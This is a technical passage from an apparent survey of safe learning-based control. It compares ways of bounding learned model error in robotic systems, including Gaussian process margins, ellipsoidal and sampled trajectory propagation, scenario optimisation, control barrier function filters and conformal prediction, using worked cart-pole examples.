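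The problem stays convex when the controller adds a margin for model error. The standard deviation of a control-affine model is the length of a vector that is linear in u, so subtracting a multiple of it from a linear safety condition gives a *second-order cone program*, a standard type of convex problem. Kazemian and colleagues derive this version, but their experiments use only the mean prediction. The problem can still be nonconvex for other reasons, such as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side and the two sets of permitted actions are disconnected.

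Zhou and colleagues measured how long the controller took to solve for a safe action on a 24-core desktop processor. On the cart-pole, it took 0.38 ms with control-affine features and 2.51 ms with ordinary random features. On the quadrotor, the times were 0.44 ms and 3.27 ms. They describe this as approximately an eightfold speedup, although the ratios are 6.6 and 7.4. The two methods also used different software, a convex optimisation package and a general nonlinear solver, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. Even the slower times are acceptable if the controller acts every 20 ms, so for systems this small the greater benefit is probably being able to rely on the solver's answer.

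### Ensembles of neural networks

Kernels and random features require the user to choose in advance how smooth the residual is. Neural networks learn suitable features from data, but an ordinary network gives only a single prediction. A *probabilistic neural network* predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and the variance represents process noise. An ensemble like the one in PETS consists of several such networks, each trained on a random resample of the data, and their disagreement is used as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

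Suppose five networks predict pushes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 on the cart at position 0.9, and each predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance of the means is 0.0002 and the average noise variance is 0.0004, so the combined standard deviation is √0.0006, or 0.024.

This estimate relies on the networks differing wherever they might be wrong. But where there is no data, resampling doesn't make them differ. Their only source of variation there is the random weights from which they started training, and they share an architecture and a training method that favour similar extrapolations. If the track is level up to 0.7 and then slopes, five networks trained on data from the level part may all wrongly predict a level track at 0.9, with little disagreement between them. A GP with a short length-scale also predicts roughly no push at 0.9, but its standard deviation returns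 to the prior value far from the data.

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses an ensemble of networks to learn the full dynamics without a nominal model. Its planner simulates several paths for each candidate action sequence, using a randomly chosen network at each step of each path. It treats the sequence as unsafe if any path violates the safety condition under the network used at that step. The planner therefore usually treats a sequence as unsafe when the networks disagree about its safety, but it does not detect errors that all the networks share.

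Their theory deals with shared errors by assuming a limit on them. Let ε_μ bound the distance between a network's predicted mean and the true mean, ε_q bound how far the network understates the spread of the next state, and L be the steepest slope of the safety function. The paper proves that the condition also holds on the real system, on average over the noise, if the network's prediction satisfies it with at least

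L(ε_μ + ε_q)

to spare. With L = 1, a mean error of 0.05 and a spread error of 0.01, the planner would need a reserve of 0.06. However, the ensemble does not supply ε_μ or ε_q. Training encourages some reserve at the states and actions in the data, which are the places where the model needs it least.

The networks also predict a normal distribution for each step. Kaypak and colleagues justify this by assuming that the true distribution has a single peak. A cart that sometimes sticks to a bumper and sometimes bounces off it would violate this assumption, and the predicted mean could lie between the two outcomes, in a state the cart never reaches.

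### Learned features with a Bayesian last layer

Lew and colleagues combine a neural network's features with the ridge regression formulas. Before deployment, they train the network on trajectories from many related systems, such as a robot carrying payloads of different masses. On the real robot, they freeze the features φ and update only the weights ω of the last layer. The updates have the same form as before, except that training also supplies the starting values, with a learned matrix Λ₀ in place of λI and a learned mean in place of zero:

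Λ = Λ₀ + Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ

ω = Λ⁻¹ (Λ₀ω₀ + Σ_i φ_i y_i).

The predicted variance is σ_ε²(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where the 1 accounts for process noise and φᵀΛ⁻¹φ for epistemic uncertainty. The training objective scores each prediction after the last layer has adapted to the earlier part of the same trajectory. It therefore favours features that make a new payload identifiable from a few observations.

Because the last layer is linear, Lew and colleagues can prove an error bound that holds at every stage of learning. Expressed as a multiplier on the epistemic standard deviation, it is

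β = √(ln(det Λ / det Λ₀) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √(r χ²).

The first square root is the same as in the data-dependent bound of Fiedler and colleagues, and the second replaces the norm bound B. The ratio r is the largest eigenvalue of Λ₀ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Λ, and χ² is the value that the sum of P squared standard normal variables exceeds with probability δ. With ten features, δ = 0.01 and a prior equally wide in every direction, the second square root is 4.8 before the learner has any data, and it shrinks as the learner reduces its uncertainty about the least certain combination of weights.

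The proof assumes that the features can reproduce the true dynamics exactly for some choice of weights, and that the prior is wide enough to contain those weights with probability at least 1 − δ over the possible systems. Unlike B, these assumptions can be tested on systems held out of the training data. Showing with 95% confidence that the prior misses fewer than 1% of systems would take about 300 held-out systems with no misses. Such a test would also provide little evidence about a different kind of payload, such as a half-full tank whose liquid moves when the robot turns. The features may not be able to represent that motion, but the epistemic variance would shrink just as fast, because, as with a GP, it does not depend on how well the model fits.

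Lew and colleagues also add a training penalty that favours smaller values of β. They say this does not compromise safety as long as both assumptions still hold. But a smaller β leaves less room for error if the features are slightly wrong, so the held-out tests should use the model trained with the penalty.

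## Carrying model error over many time steps

A controller that plans ten steps ahead has to work out how ten one-step errors combine. These errors depend on each other because the residual is one fixed function. If the model underestimates the push towards the wall at one position, it probably does so a little further along too.

Suppose the push is the same everywhere on the track, and its unknown value is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. Over ten steps the push moves the cart by ten times its value, so the error in the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.30. If the calculation instead redraws the push at every step, pushes in opposite directions partly cancel, and the standard deviation is only 0.03 × √10 = 0.095. A controller that used the smaller figure and accepted a 2% failure probability would aim 2.05 × 0.095 = 0.19 short of the wall.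 After ten steps the cart would be past the wall 26% of the time.

Redrawing is correct for process noise, which is new at each step. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per step accumulates to a standard deviation of only 0.063 over ten steps.

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated 20,000 trajectories of the stable system x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ + noise. The trajectories spread much further when the unknown offset θ stayed fixed than when it changed at every step. In the long run, a fixed offset contributes 20 times its own standard deviation to the spread, compared with 3.2 times for a changing one. A GP with a very long length-scale behaves like the fixed offset, and one with a very short length-scale behaves like the changing offset. Both GPs can have the same mean and standard deviation at each input,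 so a method that uses only those two numbers gives the same result for both.

Treating successive states as independent is a common mistake when carrying uncertainty forward. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) finds it in previous work. *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (2021) identifies the same error in continuous time, where some methods replace a fixed unknown parameter with Brownian motion, which adds a new random disturbance at every instant.

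Redrawing does not always understate the spread. If the learner has measured the push accurately at one position, its errors just to the left and right of that position tend to have opposite signs, because they come mostly from an error in the slope. These errors actually do partly cancel when a cart crosses that position.

Most methods predict several steps ahead by applying a one-step model repeatedly. The alternative, which the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the direct method, is to learn a separate model for each number of steps. Most methods avoid this because models that predict further ahead have more inputs. A one-step model of the cart-pole has five inputs, the four state variables and one force, but a ten-step model would need ten forces and so 14 inputs, which a GP needs far more data to cover.

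### Moment matching

PILCO carries uncertainty forward by *moment matching*. It starts each step with a normal distribution over the current state. The policy turns this into a joint distribution over the state and action, and the GP turns that into a distribution over the next state. This last distribution is not normal and has no convenient formula. As *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models* (2017) describes, PILCO calculates its mean and variance and passes a normal distribution with those values to the next step.

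For the one-variable cart with a fixed command u, let the current position have mean m and variance v. The next position has

mean = m + u + E[μ(x)]

variance = v + Var[μ(x)] + 2Cov[x, μ(x)] + E[σ²(x)] + σ_ε².

These averages over the possible current positions have exact formulas when the kernel is squared exponential. The program can therefore also calculate how the predicted cost changes with the policy and improve the policy by gradient descent, which made moment matching attractive for PILCO.

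The variance formula adds the model's uncertainty σ² at each step as if it were independent noise. It omits twice the covariance between the current position and the model's error. In the constant-push example, a cart that is further right than expected after nine steps has been pushed to the right, and the tenth push will be in the same direction. The variance after nine steps should be 81 × 0.0009. The tenth push adds 0.0009 and the covariance term adds 18 × 0.0009, which gives the correct total of 0.09. Without the covariance term at each step, the total after ten steps is only 0.009.

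Moment matching also loses the shape of the distribution. Suppose a pole starts upright and may fall either way, so its angle is later close to 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. The matched normal distribution has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. It gives the pole a 50% chance of being within 0.2 of upright and a 10% chance of being more than 0.5 away, but both probabilities are actually close to zero. The calculated failure probability can therefore be too low or too high, depending on where the limit is.

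Faster approximations discard more information. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces the GP's mean with a linear approximation around the predicted state for speed, and treats the state variables as independent. *Localized active learning of Gaussian process state space models* (2020) carries forward only the mean, with no uncertainty.

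Hewing and colleagues repair the straight-line version by keeping the covariances between steps. In the constant-push example, the variance after ten steps is the sum of all 100 entries in the covariance matrix of the ten pushes. Each entry is 0.0009, so the sum is 0.09, while redrawing keeps only the ten entries on the diagonal. With the repair, computation grows with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. The repaired method was almost perfect for the uncertain offset but made significant errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state. In that case the uncertainty vanishes when the state is zero, so as the predicted mean approached zero, the method stopped accounting for trajectories that were still far from zero.

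None of these methods bounds its approximation error, so a plan that satisfies the chance constraint under the approximate distribution may violate it on the real system.

### Ellipsoidal propagation

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) encloses every state the system could reach instead of approximating a distribution. Given an action and an ellipsoid that contains the current state, the method computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues published a longer version in 2019 as *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*.

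It first replaces the nominal model with a straight-line approximation around the centre of the ellipsoid, which maps the ellipsoid to another ellipsoid. It then adds a box that covers everything the approximation leaves out. In each coordinate, the half-width of the box is

βσ + L_d r + ½L_f r².

The term βσ is the uniform error bound at the centre. The term L_d r bounds how much the residual can change between the centre and the edge of the ellipsoid, where L_d is the residual's steepest possible slope and r is the distance from the centre to the furthest point. The last term accounts for the curvature of the nominal model, with L_f limiting how fast the model's slope can change. The calculation then encloses the box in an ellipsoid, adds the two ellipsoids, and encloses the sum in a third.

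The error bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and when it does, the true state lies inside every ellipsoid in the sequence. The plan is then safe if all the ellipsoids fit inside the safe set. The proof assumes that the system has no process noise, although the observations may be noisy. Bounded process noise would widen the ellipsoids further at every step.

The ellipsoids swell because each step assumes the worst case again. For the cart, the nominal model x + u is already a straight line, so L_f is zero and the half-width r of the interval grows as

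r(k+1) = (1 + L_d) r(k) + βσ.

The table uses βσ = 0.06 and a slope limit of 0.2, which follows from the kernel given earlier for the cart (s = 0.1, ℓ = 0.5, B = 1). The second column gives the half-width when the push is known to be constant.

| Steps | Constant push | Ellipsoids | Ellipsoids with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 0.19 |
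| 20 | 1.20 | 11.2 | 0.20 |

Under a constant push, the errors add up in proportion to the number of steps. The slope term makes the interval grow exponentially, because the push might differ more at the edges of a wider interval, which widens the interval further. But the cart's kernel and norm bound also limit the push to 0.1 everywhere, so no residual that satisfies the assumptions could move the cart 11.2 off course in 20 steps.

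The worst cases at different steps can also be incompatible. Suppose a mass starts at rest on a frictionless spring and is subject to an unknown constant push. The push shifts the point around which the mass swings, and the mass never moves further than twice that shift from where it started. If the push reversed after every half-swing, the mass would reach ten times that distance after ten half-swings. Ellipsoidal propagation has to allow for these reversals, even though the real push is constant, because it does not keep track of which push was assumed at earlier steps.

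Koller and colleagues stress that they do not assume independent errors, while Prajapat and colleagues object that Koller's method neglects the dependence between successive steps. Both are right, because the ellipsoids are valid however the errors depend on each other and therefore cannot exploit the fact that the residual function stays the same across steps.

Extra state variables add to the problem. The smallest ball around a four-dimensional cube has a radius twice the cube's half-width, and the calculation encloses a set in a similar way at every step.

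Much of the growth comes from planning a fixed list of actions, whereas a real controller would measure the cart's deviation and correct it. Koller and colleagues therefore plan with a feedback rule, u = K(x − p) + v, where p is the centre of the current ellipsoid, v is the planned action and K sets the strength of the correction. If the cart corrects half of any deviation at each step, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to 0.7 and the half-width levels off at 0.2 (last column). The plan must then reserve up to 0.1 of the available action for corrections. More complicated systems may have no feedback rule that shrinks the error in every direction at once.

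The longer paper also gives a version that follows the slope of the learned mean. This version may give smaller ellipsoids and needs slope limits only for known functions. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) attributes much of the exponential growth to accumulating errors from straight-line approximations. It instead uses a *contraction metric*, a distance measure computed in advance, under which a feedback controller brings nearby trajectories closer together.

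### Sampling whole functions

A third approach is to draw a complete residual function from the GP, simulate the plan with that function held fixed, and repeat with other functions. In the constant-push example, each draw sets one push for all ten steps, so the simulated positions have the correct standard deviation of 0.30. The output is a set of trajectories, which can have any shape and can split into two groups when the pole may fall either way.

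A program only needs to draw the function's values along the simulated path, not all infinitely many of them. Hewing and colleagues describe how to draw these exactly. The program draws the residual at the starting state, moves the simulated system, and treats the drawn value as an observation when it draws the next one. Suppose the cart starts at 0.5 with the kernel above and no data, and the program draws a push of 0.04. With a command of 0.1, the cart moves to 0.64. Given the first draw, the push there has mean 0.038 and standard deviation 0.027, instead of 0 and 0.1. If the simulated cart later returns to 0.5, it gets the same push of 0.04.

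The computation needed for exact draws grows with the cube of the number of steps. Goodall and Belardinelli found exact draws far too slow for choosing actions and used 500 Fourier features instead. Drawing one set of weights for the features fixes the whole function, so each further step takes the same amount of computation. In tests by Hewing and colleagues, ten features gave results almost indistinguishable from exact draws, but their systems had one state variable and no data. With more observations than features, variance starvation would make the sampled functions agree too closely in places the system has not visited.

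Unlike ellipsoids, a bundle of sampled trajectories may not enclose the true trajectory, because the true residual will almost never exactly match one of the draws. Checking 100 sampled functions therefore does not by itself prove anything about the real cart.

### How many samples are enough

Prajapat and colleagues close this gap with a theorem about the number of draws. They treat the residual d as fixed and assume that its RKHS norm is at most B. If the program draws N functions independently from the GP posterior, with

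N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − e^−(C + φ(ε))),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of them differs from d by less than ε at every state and action. Here ε is a tolerance that the user chooses, not the process noise. Nobody needs to know which draw is the close one, because the controller makes the plan safe for all of them.

The probability that a function drawn from the GP prior stays within ε of zero everywhere is e^−φ(ε), so a larger φ(ε) means that such functions are rarer. If the residual is a constant with standard deviation 0.03, a draw is within 0.01 of zero with probability 0.26, so φ is 1.3. If the residual varies along the track, it must be within 0.01 of zero at every position. If its values at five positions were independent, the probability would fall to 0.26⁵, or about 0.001, and φ would rise to 6.7.

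The constant C limits how far the true residual lies from the posterior mean μ:

½ (‖d − μ‖² + Σ_i (d(z_i) − μ(z_i))² / σ_ε²) ≤ C.

The norm is the RKHS norm, and the sum measures how far the mean is from the true residual at the observed inputs, relative to the noise. Since d is unknown, Prajapat and colleagues calculate C from the data, B and the uniform error bound. Before any data arrive, C is B²/2.

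The proof works out the probability that a single draw is close to the truth.

1. Moving the target away from the centre of the distribution lowers the probability of hitting it, but only by a limited factor. If g is a draw from a zero-mean GP and h is a function in its RKHS, the probability that g lies within ε of h is at least e^(−‖h‖²/2) times the probability that it lies within ε of zero. (The paper leaves out the square when it states this lemma, but uses it in the proof.)
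2. With h = d − μ, and the norm that belongs to the posterior, this factor is at least e^−C.
3. Data concentrate the draws, so a posterior draw stays within ε of its mean with probability at least e^−φ(ε).
4. Each draw is therefore close to d with probability at least q = e^−(C + φ(ε)). All N draws miss with probability at most (1 − q)^N, and the theorem chooses N to make this at most δ/2. The other δ/2 covers the chance that C is too small.

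We can check the first step using the constant push. If the true push is 0.06, two standard deviations from zero, the factor is e^−2, or about 0.135. A draw should then land within 0.01 of the true push with probability at least 0.135 × 0.26 = 0.035. The exact probability is 0.038, so the bound is close here.

The number of draws N depends mainly on the exponent C + φ. For δ = 0.02, N is about 680 when the exponent is 5, about 101,000 when it is 10, and about 15 million when it is 15. Reducing δ to 0.0002 only doubles these numbers. When several coordinates of the residual are unknown, their exponents add, so two coordinates that would each need about 680 draws alone need about 101,000 together. A smaller tolerance ε also raises φ. With Matérn kernels, N can grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε. With the squared exponential kernel, it grows more slowly but still faster than any power of 1/ε.

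More data can increase the number of draws the bound requires. The formula for C contains the term ½β²Σσ(z_i)²/σ_ε², which is about 13 for the 25 noisy trials at 0.5. With B = 1, C was 0.5 before those trials. The bound therefore requires several hundred thousand times as many draws after the trials as before them, since the proof uses the prior's φ in both cases. Most of this increase arises because the proof is conservative. The learning algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids it by drawing functions from the prior and then clipping each one to the error bounds. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm found safe policies with far fewer draws than the theorem requires, though the theorem then no longer guarantees their safety.

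### From a close sample to a safe trajectory

Even the close sample differs slightly from the truth, and process noise moves the real system away from every simulation. Prajapat and colleagues surround each simulated state with a ball. If the noise never exceeds w̄, the radius after k steps is

(ε + w̄)(1 + L + L² + ... + L^(k−1)),

where L limits how fast the true dynamics can separate two nearby states. (A further constant, which is 1 for the cart, scales the effect of the residual on the state.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the true trajectory stays inside the union of the balls at every step.

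This method again uses worst-case propagation, but only for the error that remains after sampling. With L = 1.2 and ε = 0.001, the radius for a noise-free cart is 0.026 after ten steps. If noise can reach 0.04, the radius is 1.06, which is longer than the track, and more samples will not reduce it. The feedback rule from the ellipsoid example reduces it to 0.13. Sampling therefore helps most when uncertainty comes mainly from lack of data rather than noise.

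Prajapat and colleagues compared their method with Koller's ellipsoids on a simulated car making an emergency lane change. The car has four state variables. The unknown part of its dynamics depends on the heading and steering angle, and the GP learned it from 45 noise-free observations on a regular grid. With δ = 0.01, they calculated the region the car could reach over 51 steps of 0.06 seconds, using 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. More samples gave a tighter region, and with enough samples the region stayed on the track. Koller's ellipsoids grew exponentially, were extremely wide after 14 steps, and became too large to compute beyond that.

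The experiment shows that holding the residual fixed can determine whether a plan counts as safe, but it favours sampling. The noise bound was only 0.000001, so the balls had to cover almost nothing except ε. The sampled regions also used a feedback rule and a distance measure optimised to reduce L to 1.0016, and Prajapat and colleagues do not state whether the ellipsoids were optimised similarly. They estimated φ by counting how many posterior draws stayed close to the mean, so the stated 99% is partly empirical.

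The number of samples also affects whether the method can run in real time. On a simulated pendulum with almost no noise, 70 samples were enough for δ = 0.001, but one iteration of the planner still took about 105 ms on a fast graphics card, longer than the pendulum's 15 ms time step.

### The scenario approach

*Scenario optimisation*, which Prajapat and colleagues trace to Calafiore and Campi (2006), also draws N random models and looks for a plan that is safe for all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ over those N draws, the chosen plan has at most probability α of being unsafe for a new model drawn from the same distribution.

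For a convex problem with n decision variables, a sufficient number of samples is

N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/δ) + n).

A plan of ten forces with α = δ = 0.02 needs about 1,400 samples, regardless of how irregular the residual is or how many state variables the system has. In a convex problem, at most n of the samples determine the best plan, and removing the rest would not change it. The rest therefore serve as independent tests, and a plan that was often unsafe would be unlikely to pass so many.

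The samples are evidence about the real system only if the real system's residual comes from the same distribution. Suppose the GP's length-scale is too long and the real track has a short steep section that hardly any sampled function contains. A plan can then be safe for 98% of the distribution and fail every time on the real track. Prajapat's theorem doesn't assume that the residual comes from this distribution, which is why it needs many more samples. It still requires the right kernel and a valid B.

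The other obstacle is that the set of safe action sequences is usually not convex when the sampled dynamics are nonlinear, so n no longer limits how many samples determine the plan. According to Prajapat and colleagues, the available results then typically give a guarantee only after the program has computed the plan. An engineer who needs a failure probability of 2% therefore cannot choose N in advance, and may have to draw more samples and plan again if the calculated bound is 5%.

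## Constraining one step at a time with barrier functions

Model error accumulates when a controller predicts many steps ahead. A *control barrier function* (CBF) lets the controller check only the next step. It is a function h that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative elsewhere, and the controller rejects any action that would make h fall too fast. If some action always passes this check, the system stays safe indefinitely. The hard parts are finding an h for which such an action always exists and allowing for the error in each one-step prediction.

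### The barrier condition

In discrete time the condition is

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − κ) h(x(k)),

where the decrease rate κ is greater than 0 and at most 1. If h(x(0)) is zero or positive, then h(x(1)) is at least (1 − κ)h(x(0)), which is also zero or positive. The same argument applies to every later step, so

h(x(k)) ≥ (1 − κ)^k h(x(0)) ≥ 0.

Control theorists call the safe set *forward invariant* in this case, because a system that starts inside it never leaves.

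For the one-variable cart with a wall at 1, h(x) = 1 − x is the distance to the wall. With κ = 0.7, the cart may cover up to 70% of the remaining distance in one step, so from 0.8 it may move as far as 0.94. With κ = 0.1, it may move only as far as 0.82. With κ = 1, it may go right up to the wall, since the condition then requires only that the next state be safe. A smaller κ also leaves more room for prediction error. At 0.8 with κ = 0.7, the cart can overshoot its predicted position by anything less than 0.06 without reaching the wall.

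If the action is a force, h usually cannot depend on position alone. In the usual simulation scheme, a force applied now changes the velocity at the next step and the position one step later. The next position is therefore the same for every force, so the condition cannot rule out unsafe forces while allowing safe ones. The cart-pole's safe set avoids this because its formula, 1 − p²/2.5² − ṗ²/3.0², includes the velocity.

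A safety filter applies this condition to a proposed action u_ref by solving

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² over u

subject to h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(x) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

If the proposal violates either constraint, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies both.

### Margins from a Gaussian process

The filter needs a prediction of the next state, which depends on the learned residual. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, model the residual with a GP and subtract a margin for its error. They restrict h to the form h(x) = vᵀx + q, where v holds one weight for each state variable. Suppose the residual in coordinate i lies within βσ_i of the predicted mean μ_i. In the worst case every coordinate errs in the direction that lowers h, which reduces h by β Σ|v_i|σ_i.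 The condition becomes

vᵀ(f̂(x, u) + μ(x)) + q − β Σ_i |v_i| σ_i(x) ≥ (1 − κ) h(x).

For the cart this simplifies to

u ≤ κ(1 − x) − μ − βσ.

At x = 0.8, with κ = 0.7 and the earlier prediction of μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.03, the largest permitted command is 0.03 when β = 2. When β = 6.6, the uniform bound's multiplier, the command must be a retreat of at least 0.108. Neither figure allows for process noise, because the theory assumes deterministic dynamics.

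The paper gives β = 2 as the value for 95% confidence, but that value gives 95% only for one coordinate at one state. The paper's theorem that the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ requires a uniform bound, so β = 2 doesn't guarantee safety with 95% probability.

Restricting h to weighted sums also restricts the safe set to regions with flat sides. A round obstacle is a problem in discrete time because h at the next state is then a curved function of the action, and the permitted actions may not form a convex set. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, avoid this by working in continuous time. If the dynamics are control-affine, the rate of change of h is linear in the action whatever the shape of h, and the filter remains a quadratic program, which a solver can handle quickly. With f̂ + ĝu for the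 nominal rate of change of the state, the simplest version of the condition is

∇h(x)ᵀ(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + μ(x)) − β Σ_i |∂h/∂x_i| σ_i(x) ≥ −a h(x),

where the positive constant a plays the role of κ. The margin is the same as before, with the slopes of h in place of the weights. A continuous-time condition holds only at the instant the controller checks it, so the controller must solve the program often enough to cover the time between checks.

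Both methods learn the residual as a function of the state alone. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) also gives the GP the action as input, and it allows any safety function whose slope never exceeds some limit L. The margin is Lβσ, where σ is the sum of the standard deviations of all the state variables. This formula is simpler but can give a much larger margin. Suppose that βσ is 0.001 each for the cart's position and the pole's angle and 0.03 for each velocity, and that the cart is at position 2 with a velocity of 1. Weighting each error by the slope of h at that state gives a margin of about 0.007. The steepest slope anywhere in the safe set is 0.8, so the simpler formula gives 0.8 × 0.062 = 0.05. It includes errors in the pole's angle and angular velocity, which have no effect on h.

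Filters of this kind worked well in simple simulations. Cheng and colleagues gave their filter a pendulum model whose mass and length were both 40% too large, and required the pendulum to stay within one radian of upright. Two model-free learners never left this region with the filter, but both violated the limit severely without it. In a second task, the learner controlled the fourth car in a line of five and had to keep two metres from its neighbours. The filtered learners had no violations, but the unfiltered ones collided in almost all trials. Emam and colleagues report no violations in a similar car task or with a wheeled robot that had to avoid round obstacles, over ten random seeds per method. The unknown disturbances in their tests were small and smooth, which may explain why β = 2 was enough.

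### Learning behind a filter

If the learner does not account for the filter, it treats the filter's corrections as part of the dynamics. Near an obstacle, a small change in the proposed action can then cause a sudden change in what the system does.

Cheng and colleagues train a neural network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and add its output to the policy's proposed actions. Later policies therefore start from actions that are already close to safe. In the pendulum task, the first policy pushed the pendulum to the edge of the permitted region, where the filter held it. With the last policy, the filter no longer intervened.

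Emam and colleagues instead calculate how the corrected action changes with the proposed action, and use this when they update the policy. In the car task, their learner needed far fewer episodes than the alternatives, and a baseline that ignored the corrections failed to learn anything useful in several trials. With the wheeled robot, this change alone made little difference.

A learner can also adapt too closely to the obstacles it trained with. Emam and colleagues tested the wheeled robot's policy on 200 new obstacle layouts, and it reached the goal in 17% of them. A version that left future corrections out of its estimate of future reward reached the goal in 63%, compared with 81% for a policy trained without obstacles. Leaving them out did not affect safety during training, since the filter still corrected every action.

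### When no action is admissible

Every guarantee so far assumes that the filter's optimisation has a solution. There may be none if the actuator is too weak. On the boundary of the cart-pole's safe set, with the cart moving outwards, h stops falling only if the cart decelerates at 1.44 times its position or more. At the end of the track, it must decelerate at 3.6, which takes a force of about 3.7 with the pole upright. If the motor can produce a force of only 3, the safe set contains moving states beyond position 2.03 from which no permitted force prevents a violation. The function h is then not a valid barrier function for that motor. Cheng and colleagues assume a valid one and note that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

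A margin for model error can also leave no admissible action, even when the system is in no danger. With a margin S, in units of h, the predicted h must be at least (1 − κ)h(x) + S. Ignoring the pole, a cart at rest cannot raise h within one step, because any force gives it some speed. The best action is to stay still, which leaves h unchanged and meets the condition only if κh ≥ S. At position 2.49, h is 0.008. If κ = 0.7 and S = 0.01, then κh is only 0.0056, so no action is admissible.

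One solution is to add a *slack variable* s, which relaxes the condition to

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(x) − s.

The optimisation penalises s very heavily (Cheng and colleagues suggest a weight of 10¹²), so it uses as little slack as possible. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the purpose of the slack as avoiding deadlock when no safe action is available. The relaxed condition still limits the violation. If s never exceeds s_max, the function h + s_max/κ satisfies the original barrier condition, and the system stays where

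h(x) ≥ −s_max/κ.

With s_max = 0.01, h can fall to −0.014 if κ = 0.7 and to −0.1 if κ = 0.1. A small κ makes the system approach the boundary slowly, but it also lets the system return slowly after a violation. These bounds hold only if s stays below s_max throughout the enlarged set, which the engineer has to establish separately.

Zhao and colleagues design the safety function so that an admissible action always exists. Let r be the distance to an obstacle, r_min the smallest permitted distance and ṙ the rate at which r changes. In the notation used here, their function is

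h(x) = r − r_min + c ṙ.

They assume that at every state some action can increase ṙ by at least a fixed amount. If the weight c is large enough, that action also raises h enough to cover the GP margin. They prove that a safe action then exists at every state with probability at least 1 − δ.

However, the proof assumes deterministic dynamics and noise-free observations, and it needs data from a fine grid over the whole state space. With 100 points for each of the cart-pole's four state variables, the grid has 100 million states. Many of them are unsafe, so collecting the data on a real cart would be unsafe.

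### Split conformal prediction

A GP margin depends on a kernel, a norm bound and a multiplier, any of which may be wrong. *Conformal prediction* sets the margin from the model's past errors instead, without assuming a form for the model. In both their papers, Zhou and colleagues apply it directly to the barrier condition. Their filter predicts

G(x, u) = h(predicted next state) − (1 − κ) h(x).

After the step, putting the actual next state into the same formula gives the true value G*. The absolute difference |G* − G| is the *score* for that step. The score is a single number however many state variables there are, because it measures only the error in the predicted h.

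The *split* version of the method keeps a set of N calibration transitions out of the data used to fit the model. It sorts their scores and takes the one with rank

r = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the margin S, where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 200 and α = 0.02, r is 197, so S is the fourth-largest score. The filter then permits an action only if G(x, u) ≥ S.

The guarantee requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks among itself and the 200 calibration scores, so the probability that it is no larger than the 197th smallest calibration score is at least 197/201, or 98.0%. A poor model makes the scores larger and the margin wider but doesn't change this probability. For α = 0.02, the engineer needs at least 49 calibration scores, because with fewer the formula gives a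 rank above N and only an infinite interval satisfies the guarantee.

This guarantee is called *marginal coverage* because the probability is an average over all the situations in which the method might be used. An interval can therefore have a low overall miss rate but still miss often near the wall, where a filter matters most. For example, if the cart spends 4% of its steps near the wall, and the interval misses the true value at half of those steps and never elsewhere, the overall miss rate is 2%.

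The 98% is also an average over calibration sets. With 200 independent scores, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point across those sets. The GP bound has a separate parameter, δ, for the probability of unlucky data, but marginal coverage combines that probability with α.

The violation rate can be far below the miss rate because some misses are harmless. The score treats errors in both directions alike, but only overly optimistic predictions threaten safety. If the errors are symmetric, half of the misses are harmless for this reason. Even an optimistic miss breaks the safety rule only if the error exceeds S by more than (1 − κ)h(x), the margin that the barrier condition keeps in reserve.

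### Why learning breaks exchangeability

A learning controller violates exchangeability in several ways. It refits the model after each episode, so old scores measure the errors of a different model. Its policy also changes, taking the system to new states where the residual may be harder to predict. Consecutive scores are correlated because a cart that is near the wall at one step is usually near it at the next.

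If only the visited states changed, the method could weight the old scores to match the new conditions. This requires knowing, or estimating very accurately, how much more often the new policy visits each state. Another approach handles more general changes by giving more weight to data from conditions closer to the present. According to *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024), the weights must then be independent of the data, so they could halve with each older episode but could not depend on how the observed scores have changed.

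### The adaptive update

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval according to its recent record instead. Their method replaces the fixed α in the rank formula with a working level α(k), which changes after every step:

α(k+1) = α(k) + η(α − e(k)).

Here e(k) is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.02 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers α(k) by 0.0098 and a hit raises it by 0.0002, so 49 hits cancel one miss.

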